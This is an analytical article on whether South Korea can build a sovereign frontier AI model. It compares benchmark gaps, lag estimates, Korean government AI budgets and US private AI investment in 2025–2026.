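# Can a Mid-Sized Country Close the Gap to Frontier AI Models? Korea's Budget and US Private Investment

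## What a frontier model is and why countries want their own

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run or control without another country's permission. The idea has gained support because companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable AI models, while people and firms everywhere use them. According to the foreword to the *AI Index Report* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, AI sovereignty became a central organising principle of government action on AI in 2025. South Korea's government has funded the idea because it wants a domestic model that can compete with the world's best. Whether a country of Korea's size can have one depends partly on budgets and partly on chips, timing and what other developers release for free.

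### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data, such as text, code and images, and that others can adapt to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models in the world at a given date, and which models qualify can change within months. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, led the field. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 1 December Amazon had released a model of about the same strength for anyone to download. By then Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 twice.

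Legislators need a fixed definition of a frontier model. California's Senate Bill 53, of 2025, defines one as any foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The largest training runs probably passed that threshold in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international scientific review. As chips improve, more developers will pass it, so a country could one day own a model that legally counts as frontier but that few people would choose over the best ones. For a country trying to catch up, the only useful definition is one that moves as the best models improve.

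A model consists mostly of a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting those numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Compute means this computing work or the chips that do it. Besides the final run, a developer usually pays for many smaller experiments beforehand, for buying or cleaning data, and for further training afterwards to make the model useful. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Its cost grows with every customer, so a popular model still needs chips long after its training has ended.

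Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, and none included the account of training data required by the stricter definition of open-source AI. Without that account, people can use a model but cannot rebuild it. Even using one can be hard because of its size. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it has 64 or more AI chips.

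Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the labour of producing good answers from scratch. Many observers believe that Chinese laboratories owe much of their speed to distillation. Several of those laboratories deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

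### Who builds the leading models

In early December 2026 the leading AI developers are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but their order depends on who is testing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, Google's models took the first three places in the week of 16 to 22 November. A Meta model came fourth, and Anthropic's models filled the rest of the top ten. OpenAI had none in the top ten, and the best Chinese model was 22nd. IT之家, the Chinese technology site that reported the ranking in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), warned that Arena measures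 users' preferences and should not be treated as a test of ability.

The closest followers are Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Tencent. Most of them publish the weights of at least some models. Estimates of how far they trail depend on the measure used. Raschka calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level a closed American model had reached 93 days earlier. Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American developers guard against distillation. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

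The gap also widens and narrows over time. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or exceed Anthropic's flagship model at the time, according to Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers*. Three months later, after several American releases, no Chinese laboratory was level with the leaders on either ranking.

There are far fewer developers outside these two countries. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that both fall below the Californian compute threshold. Korea fits the paper's description of an "AI middle power", a place that hosts no frontier developer but has real influence over how people use and regulate the models.

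American developers get their money from investors, cloud companies and, increasingly, customers. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion and Anthropic $13 billion in single funding rounds, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Cloud companies build data centres and rent them out, so a developer doesn't have to buy all its chips in advance. OpenAI, for instance, has signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle that begins in 2027. By early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $19 billion. Developers can use this revenue to pay for part of their next model, which a state-funded newcomer cannot do until it has customers.

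### Korea's position

South Korea is better placed to develop AI than most countries of its size. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers, and most of the high-bandwidth version that AI chips depend on. The country also has large technology and telecoms groups, such as LG, SK, Naver and Kakao, and ranks first in AI patents per head, according to AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, a newsletter digest of the Stanford survey. The government has two programmes intended to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The foundation model project, officially the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, is a state-run competition that began in June 2025. Three teams remain, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*: SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage. The separate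 frontier AI project is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money.

The second programme's goal is less settled than its budget. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a model that can compete with leading Chinese open models. Officials had earlier spoken of a model on a par with global frontier models, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model*. By the estimates above, these two targets are at least three months apart.

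### Why governments want their own

Korean ministers' most stressed reason for wanting a domestic frontier model is the fear of losing access to foreign ones. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, has argued that Korea needs its own to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations. At a press conference in July 2026, he said that the United States had moved from promoting open models towards closed ones, and that China might do the same with the models it now gives away. He added that governments would seek more control over frontier models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons" (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

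He had a recent example in Claude Fable 5, which topped the Intelligence Index in mid-June but was "currently unavailable", according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A week later, the US administration was still debating, on safety and national security grounds, how Anthropic should release it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The episode shows that access can stop at short notice, but not that Washington would cut off an ally for good, since Fable 5 was back on sale by the autumn.

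In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare relying on another country's AI to flying from its airfields, which may one day be shut. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Korea's plan would give it partial control. It plans to spend more than four-fifths of the frontier project's state money on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. A Korean model trained on them would free its users from American model companies but leave the country dependent on an American chip designer.

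Security is a second motive, though it supports building a frontier model less directly than it seems to. Bae told the National Assembly in October that Korea needed the frontier project partly to respond to cybersecurity threats, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). But in July he had said that Korean developers could build a model that finds a wide range of software weaknesses by fine-tuning their existing models, and that the public sector would start using it before the end of the year. The security argument for a frontier model therefore depends on the hardest cases, where an attacker has a stronger model than the defender. Korean officials have been thinking about those cases since Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, appeared in April.

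Most national AI strategies mention language and culture. A model trained mainly on English can write fluent Korean and still be unreliable on Korean law, history or official forms. Here too, a country can get much of what it wants without building a frontier model, by training an existing model further on local material.

The industrial motive is harder to satisfy that way. As Schwab and colleagues put it, a middle power must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax. If AI takes over a large share of office work, a growing part of what Korean firms now pay in wages could go abroad as subscription fees. Governments also want to keep the engineers and know-how that a domestic developer gathers, and Korean officials have cited this as a reason to keep the older programme.

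### The sceptics' answer

Sceptics reply that most users need good AI and care little where it comes from. Adoption figures partly support this view. Stanford HAI puts the share of people using generative AI at 61% in Singapore, which has no frontier developer, and at 28.3% in the United States, which has nearly all of them. The comparison is shaky, since another survey in the same report puts the US figure at 56% of adults. Still, neither US figure is evidence that a country must build the models to use them widely.

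The sceptics' economic argument is better. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it is worth $172 billion a year to users, far more than the industry earns from them. Stanford HAI compares this with an older estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 3% of the social gains from major technologies. If AI follows that pattern, a country gains far more by using the models well than by owning the company that makes them.

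In tests by Artificial Analysis in the summer of 2026, a complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. A Korean model that was merely respectable would have to win users from models that were better or almost free. Korea's own programmes could also compete with each other for users. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University has warned that if the frontier project succeeds, users may prefer its model to the one from the older competition.

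According to Schwab and colleagues, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that countries without a frontier developer absorb AI's disruption while capturing few of its gains, but calls the impulse toward sovereignty a miscalibrated reflex that leaves them on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they should work on how people deploy AI instead.

The two sides disagree mainly about how reliable foreign supply is. The sceptics' calculations hold as long as American companies sell to everyone and Chinese companies publish their weights. If either stopped, Korea could keep using the open models it had already downloaded, but it would miss later versions. The harm would depend on how fast frontier models improve, and in 2026 they have improved very fast. A domestic model is a kind of insurance against this, and its value depends on how much it costs and how well it could replace foreign models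 when Korea needed it.

### What a national attempt competes with

Korea does not have to match total US private investment in AI to develop a frontier model. Private investors put about $286 billion into US AI companies in 2025, roughly forty times the Korean government's whole AI budget for 2026. But that money went to 1,953 newly funded companies and to many older ones that raised further funding, and most of them will never train a frontier model.

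A country that wants its own frontier model has to compete with a single leading developer, which is hard enough. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion, according to Stanford HAI, sharply up on the year before. Salaries, data and other costs come on top, so a developer at the very front already spends tens of billions of dollars a year. Korea's frontier project requires participating companies to match the state's $3.5 billion with private money. If they match it won for won, the total will be close to what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. But the Korean money will not start to flow until 2027, when the leaders will probably be spending several times as much.

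The question is whether a country with resources on that scale can build a model no more than a stated number of months behind the best one on sale, and do so again each time the best one improves.

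## Setting the target and measuring the gap

The number of months in that question is a policy choice, and Korean officials have set different targets at different times. Their aim for the frontier AI project has ranged from matching the world's best models to competing with the leading Chinese open models. Teams in the foundation model project were to reach 95% of the performance of leading models. These goals differ greatly in difficulty and cost. The 95% goal is also incomplete unless it names an index, because the same model can reach 95% of the leader's score on one index and 77% on another.

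### Parity, a steady lag or good enough

Parity means matching the best model on sale on the same day. It is the most expensive target because the leading developers keep replacing their models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had released a model every 51 days on average since AI agents became the main product. A country that caught up one month could be behind again the next. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it ranked second of the 155 models that Epoch AI then tracked. It now ranks 37th of 240, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

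A steady lag means staying a set number of months behind the frontier, which makes each model cost much less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Much of the saving comes from what a follower can copy. But a follower has to keep spending, because a developer that trains one good model and stops will fall further behind with every new release.

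A country can also aim for a fixed standard in a stated use, such as drafting official letters in correct Korean. That standard doesn't rise as frontier models improve, and a government may be able to meet it by adapting a model that someone else trained. In June 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, scored 44 on the Intelligence Index at an average cost of $0.04 per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 4.8, then the best model on sale, scored 56 and cost $1.78. If a 44-point model can do the job, there is little benefit in paying about 45 times as much for the better one. Cyber defence is an exception, because the standard rises whenever attackers get a better model.

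### What goes into an index score

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of the Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Four of the tests count for 15% each. One of them, AA-Briefcase, has tasks from simulated business projects that span several weeks and involve thousands of files. In another, FrontierCode 2.0, a model changes the code of open-source projects. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model does research tasks by typing commands into a computer. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions, and a third of its weight depends on how well a model avoids guessing when it does not know the answer.

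Artificial Analysis converts these very different results into points. For AA-Briefcase, AI judges check each submission against a list and compare submissions in pairs to produce a rating. The mark is the rating minus 500, divided by 2,000. A rating of 1,000, the level of GPT-5.5 at medium effort, therefore earns a quarter of the marks, or 3.75 of the index's 100 points. On some other tests, a single mistake can reduce the mark to zero. This happens on FrontierCode when a change fails any blocking check, and on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, when a model breaks a rule, however much of the task it completed. So a score of 47 doesn't mean that a model gets 47% of its work right.

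To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks, estimating each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as each has enough public scores. The estimates have wide margins. In May, Epoch put Kimi K2.6 at 152 (range 148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 (range 156 to 167).

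On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 scored 95% as high as the strongest American model, which would have met the Korean goal. On the Intelligence Index in June, it scored 43 against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8, or 77%. Percentages on the ECI are nearly always high because the scale has no natural zero. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, gets 79% of GPT-5.5 Pro's score, although few people would choose it for serious work today. A percentage target therefore has to specify the index.

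A high score can come partly from practice on the tests. Cloutier and Kan's team point out that developers can build training exercises that closely mimic the tasks in a public benchmark. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its index "to prevent gaming". The current index includes private tasks from AutomationBench and public ones from HLE-Diamond, a general-knowledge test.

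The index also doesn't test Korean. It is mainly a text-based test in English, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately, with about 400 multiple-choice questions per language. Those questions are weak evidence of whether a model knows Korean law or can write an official letter. Money Today's *Ahead of the second evaluation of DOKPA-MO, an unexpected twist emerges* (2026) cites the lack of a Korean test as one reason the scores alone can't establish how competitive a domestic model is.

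Reliability is harder to see in the index, which generally counts the share of attempts that succeed. A model that solves every task 60% of the time gets the same score as one that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. A company automating its invoices would much prefer the second model, because it could hand over the tasks that always work. Cost and speed appear beside the index but do not affect the score. In June, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 1.6 minutes for an average task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5.

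### User votes and the 2.7% gap

The most quoted figure for the gap between the two leading countries comes from users' votes on Arena. According to Stanford HAI, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

Arena turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The top models had ratings of about 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points. With that lead, the American model would win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one, leaving ties aside (1 / (1 + 10<sup>−40/400</sup>) ≈ 0.56).

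The 2.7% itself has no useful meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. Stanford HAI's 3.3% gap between closed and open models converts in the same way to a predicted vote split of about 57 to 43.

A developer can trail the leader narrowly in votes and still be several months behind. Voters probably ask many questions that all the leading models answer well, and they judge a reply by how it reads, usually without checking it. The Intelligence Index tests models on long tasks with right and wrong outcomes, where their results differ more. Votes and tests can also rank developers differently, as they did with OpenAI in late November. People who use the models daily may disagree with both. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on a set of benchmarks that SemiAnalysis chose, but Cloutier and colleagues still preferred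 Fable for their own work, partly because of the software that Anthropic has built around it.

### Counting the gap in months

Measuring the gap as a time lag gives planners a unit they can use. Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models for each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open model available that day, and counted the time since then as the lag. The average was four months. Epoch AI had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

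The word "significantly" makes a large difference to the estimated lag. Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It treated an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous rule. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. A government that wants a model at least as good as a particular American one should plan on a six-month lag.

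Epoch's other estimate, that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, looks inconsistent with these figures because the best open models are now mostly Chinese. The difference is probably because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models in 2023 and 2024, which shortened the average gap for open models but not for Chinese ones.

The lag is longer in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model in cyber capability in October 2026, six to seven months behind closed models. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test of visual and spatial reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. The US government's Center for AI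 Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The lag in cyber capability is awkward for Korea because cyber security is among its ministers' main reasons for wanting a frontier model.

Private tests also show a longer lag than public ones. A separate analysis from the first half of 2026 covered 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Practice on public tests is the obvious explanation, but part of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. To keep the questions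 secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups sometimes make a model perform slightly worse. Epoch also thinks its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

These estimates all start from a model's release date, but developers often have a model for months before that. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier's team. If Claude Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the gap before Anthropic released Fable, the public model of that class, was 114 days. A follower four months behind the best released models may therefore be seven or eight months behind the best models inside the laboratories. Korean firms compete with what others can buy, but a security service may have to worry about models that nobody can buy yet.

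It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, while Cloutier and colleagues found that open models were catching up faster. In their reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, an open model took 8.5 months to match the first leader. In the agentic era, it took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six to pass GPT-5.2. They measure how long it takes to catch a particular leader, using new tests for each era, whereas Epoch measures the gap to whichever model leads on each day. Followers can therefore catch a particular leader sooner than before without getting any closer to the current one.

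### Korea's scores against the 95% goal

A fair calculation needs the leader's score on the same version of the index at about the same date. On 6 August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1, with Claude Opus 5 first at 63 points. A week later it published scores on that version for the four teams then in the foundation model project. Kim (2026) reported those scores in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*.

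| Model | Developer | Score, August 2026 | Share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63 | 100% |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | 75% |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 | 59% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | 49% |

A team needed 60 points to reach 95%. The best Korean model fell 13 points short, and the other three fell at least 23 short. The science ministry presented the scores more positively, emphasising that all four models had scored above 31 and that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). That rank must count developers, or something similar, since at least ten individual models had already scored above 47. Motif then lost its place because the judges gave more weight to practical use than to benchmarks.

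The scores can be converted into months only roughly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released on 19 February, scored 46 on the June version of the index, and the August revision changed most scores by less than a point. Motif 3 reached 47 almost six months later. Between those dates the leader's score rose by 17 points, or about three a month. At that rate K-EXAONE 2.0 was ten or eleven months behind, assuming the frontier had moved at the same speed before February.

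The 95% goal can also be expressed as a time lag. By 6 August Opus 5 led with a score of 63, so reaching 95% required about 60, which Claude Fable 5 had scored in June. The goal therefore amounted to being about two months behind the leader, a shorter lag than any of Epoch's averages for the best open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 95% briefly, scoring 57 on 16 July when the leader had 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). By 6 August its unchanged score was 90% of Opus 5's.

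Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said in August that the gap to the world's top models had narrowed since the first round of the competition. That is true of Motif 3, but LG's gap widened in points and narrowed only slightly as a share of the leader's score. LG's first K-EXAONE scores 22 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2*. That is 24 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came out about five weeks after LG announced its results. K-EXAONE 2.0 was 32 points below Opus 5. As a share of the leader's score, LG went from 48% to 49%.

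Artificial Analysis made its index harder between January and August, which made it look as if LG had gone backwards. The Korea Times (2026) reported a score of 32 for the first K-EXAONE in January, and its successor scored 31 in August. On the version now in use, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scores 9, according to Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2*. That is 14% of Claude Fable 5.2's 65 points in late November, down from 56% in August, although A.X K2 itself has not changed. The fall comes partly from better American models and partly from harder tests.

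Equal scores can also mislead. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47 points on the current index, the same as Motif 3 had in August, but the scores come from different versions of the index and do not mean the models are equally capable. Raschka records the date of his data because a change in a score may reflect a change in the tests.

On 26 August, Artificial Analysis called Korea a clear third in the world, behind the United States and China. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reported that by then another Upstage model, Solar Pro 4, had scored 42 points. But the ranking shows little about how far Korea is behind. In the same month Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 52. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that this model, with 27 billion parameters, was one point behind Chinese models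 with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had contrasted Korea's models of roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters with frontier models of several trillion, and promised more chips and data. But size can't be the whole explanation if a model with less than a tenth of the parameters does better than all the Korean ones. For a government that only wants a capable model under its own control, the Qwen result also means that a Korean model has to do something that a free download does not.

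### LG's own results in November

In November LG AI Research gave developers free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, an improved version of its August entry. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that the model's performance across 24 benchmarks had risen by more than 70% since July. It scored 74.6 on AutomationBench, about level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (74.9) and ahead of GLM 5.3 (71.6). LG also reported scores of 77.3 on Claw-Eval (workplace problems), 78.0 on BrowseComp (web research) and 59.2 on SWE-Bench Pro (software development).

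The gains may well be real, but they deserve less weight than the August score because LG chose the tests and the rival models, and ran the tests itself. It used open datasets, whose tasks any developer can practise on. Its AutomationBench figure is not comparable with the one in the Intelligence Index, which comes from 657 private tasks. DeepSeek's Flash models are its smaller and cheaper line, and LG's published comparisons include no leading American model. The significance of a 70% improvement also depends on the starting score. A model that goes from 20% to 34% on a test has improved by 70% but still fails about two-thirds of the tasks.

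LG's January results are another reason for caution. The company announced that the first K-EXAONE had come top in 10 of the 13 benchmarks in the project's first round, with an average of 72 points. The same model scored 32 on the version of the Intelligence Index in use at the time.

LG plans to finish a model with "frontier-level performance" by January 2027. Reaching 95% of the leading model's late-November score would take 62 points on the Intelligence Index, 15 more than the best Chinese model has.

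## Comparing US private AI investment with Korea's AI budget

US private AI investment in 2025 was forty times the Korean government's AI budget for 2026, and people often use this ratio to judge whether Korea can afford a score like that. The two amounts have little in common, and neither is a budget for building models. The US figure is money that companies raised from investors, while the Korean figure is money that ministries planned to spend on purposes ranging from buying chips to helping factories adopt AI.

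### How Quid counts the $285.9 billion

Stanford HAI takes the US figure, $285.9 billion, from the data company Quid's database of AI deals. Quid tracks private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings, which together reached $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025. Private investment made up $344.7 billion of that total, and US companies received 83% of the private investment. The private investment figures include only private financing events, such as venture capital or private equity rounds, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

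This definition leaves out some of the year's best-known AI deals. The cloud company CoreWeave raised $1.5 billion in a public offering when it listed on the stock market, and OpenAI acquired IO, a hardware start-up, for $6.5 billion. Google paid $2.4 billion in licence fees to Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hired its key staff, a deal that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories.

The definition also covers many companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. Worldwide, $143.2 billion went to firms working on AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, a category so broad that Stanford HAI warns against treating it as a measure of any one of those activities. Another $31.6 billion went to data management and processing, and $22.3 billion to medicine and pharmaceuticals. The total also includes legal software, drones and marketing tools.

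A few very large deals account for much of the money. Quid recorded 5,505 private deals worldwide in 2025, and only 28 exceeded $1 billion. More than four-fifths were under $50 million. Another 324 were of undisclosed size, and they seem to add nothing to the total, because the published average of $66.5 million is correct only if they are excluded. If Quid counted that year's funding rounds for OpenAI ($40 billion) and Anthropic ($13 billion) in full, those two deals made up nearly a fifth of the US total.

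The investment is just as concentrated geographically. Companies in California raised $218 billion, about 76% of the national total. Colorado came second with $19 billion, and more than half of the states got less than $100 million each. Stanford HAI says the state data are not exhaustive, but the gaps are very unlikely to change that pattern. The headline comparison is largely between Korea's budget and investment in a few dozen companies around San Francisco.

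### What Korea's AI budget includes

The Korean government counts its AI spending in several ways, and news reports often mix them up. The dollar amounts below use 1,328 won to the dollar, the rate used in The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026).

| Amount (won) | In dollars | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 trillion | $2.5 billion | 2025 | AI spending by all ministries |
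| 10.1 trillion | $7.6 billion | 2026 | All ministries, as proposed |
| 9.9 trillion | $7.5 billion | 2026 | All ministries, final |
| 9.4 trillion | $7.1 billion | 2027 | The science ministry only, final |
| About 16.5 trillion | $12.4 billion | 2027 | All ministries, as proposed |
| 21.3 trillion | $16.0 billion | 2027 | AI plus chips, power and water supply, as proposed |

The 2025 figure comes from Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, who said in January 2026 that the government had tripled its AI budget from 3.3 to 9.9 trillion won (ZDNet Korea, *류제명 차관 "국가 AI 기술력, G3 수준으로 끌어올려야*, 2026). The tripling is only approximate, because the science ministry alone spent 3.44 trillion won on AI in 2025, according to 유 (2025), *과기정통부 내년 예산안 23조7000억원…반도체·AI에 쏟아붓는다*. One ministry cannot have spent more than the whole government, so the two figures must use different definitions or versions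 of the budget. Perhaps only one of them includes the 2025 supplementary budget, which paid for 13,000 AI chips.

The government proposed 10.1 trillion won for 2026, and the final figure was 9.9 trillion. The difference is probably due to the National Assembly's cuts to some AI projects during its negotiations, which Kim (2025) reported in *National Assembly passes 727.9 trillion won budget for next year*. People still cite both figures.

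The presidential committee on AI strategy later published a breakdown of the 9.9 trillion won, which ZDNet Korea's *대한민국 AI 3강 간다"…정부, 10조 프로젝트 공개* (2026) summarised. The science ministry got 5.1 trillion won, the industry ministry 1.7 trillion and the ministry for small businesses 0.9 trillion. The main programme for buying and providing compute received 2.1 trillion, about a fifth of the total. Another 0.6 trillion was to help companies bring AI products to market quickly, and 0.3 trillion went into a fund for start-ups.

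The science ministry's 9.4 trillion won for 2027 is only its share of the government's AI budget, up 84% from 5.1 trillion. It is therefore not a cut from the 9.9 trillion won budgeted across the government for 2026. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) puts the 2027 total at about 16.5 trillion won, of which the ministry's share is 57%. *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026) reports a planned 67% increase over 2026, which gives the same total. On 24 November, Lee Jin-su, the ministry's AI policy planning officer, gave a round figure of 16 trillion won, according to TMTPost's *韩国科技部：明年人工智能政府预算为16万亿韩元*.

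The largest number, 21.3 trillion won, covers AI and three "megaprojects": semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Seoul Shinmun's *3대 메가프로젝트·AI에 21.3조…李정부 ‘성장 승부수’ 띄운다[2027년 예산안]* (2026) lists 5.2 trillion for the country's own AI models, 3.4 trillion for chips, 3.1 trillion for physical AI, 2.4 trillion for public AI services, 2.1 trillion each for AI education and for power and water supply, and 0.5 trillion for data centres. Those items add up to 18.8 trillion, so the list is incomplete. The amount for power and water includes 500 billion won of new capital for the state electricity company, according to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026). Few people would call that AI spending, though Korea may well need a stronger grid to run AI data centres.

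English-language coverage of the 21.3 trillion won already contains some errors. The Financial News headline gives 340 billion won for semiconductors, a tenth of Seoul Shinmun's figure, which must be a slip because the article itself allots 1.5 trillion won to a single chip cluster. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) describes the frontier project's 4.7 trillion won as separate from the 21.3 trillion, although Seoul Shinmun's list includes model development in that total. Adding the two probably counts the Korean model twice.

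Even the 16.5 trillion won may include some spending on chips. The industry ministry plans to spend 3.7 trillion won in 2027 on AI and major projects that include semiconductors, up from 1.69 trillion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Industry Ministry budget jumps 42% for AI* (2026). The committee had counted almost exactly 1.69 trillion as the ministry's AI budget for 2026.

### What the National Assembly passed

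On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget of 825 trillion won ($621.4 billion) by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to UA.News' *South Korea approves record budget for 2027* (2026), which cites the Korea Herald. Members cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's draft and added 10.3 trillion, a net increase of 4.1 trillion.

The National Assembly left the science ministry's AI budget unchanged. The ministry will have 29.7 trillion won in total, including 9.4 trillion for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). Few details are public so far. After the vote, the ministry released an outline of about two pages, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*. The figure of 16 trillion won for all ministries dates from before the vote, and the Assembly may have changed the other ministries' share, as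 it seems to have done a year earlier.

### The ratios

| Comparison | United States | Korea | Ratio | Share of US GDP | Share of Korean GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private investment 2025, Korean government AI budget 2026 | $285.9bn | $7.5bn | 38 | 0.92% | 0.37% |
| Private investment in both countries, 2025 | $285.9bn | $1.78bn | 161 | 0.92% | 0.09% |
| US private investment in generative AI 2025, Korean government AI budget 2026 | $163.6bn | $7.5bn | 22 | 0.53% | 0.37% |
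| US private investment 2025, Korean government AI budget 2025 | $285.9bn | $2.5bn | 115 | 0.92% | 0.12% |
| US private investment 2025, Korean government AI budget 2027 (proposed) | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 | 0.92% | 0.62% |

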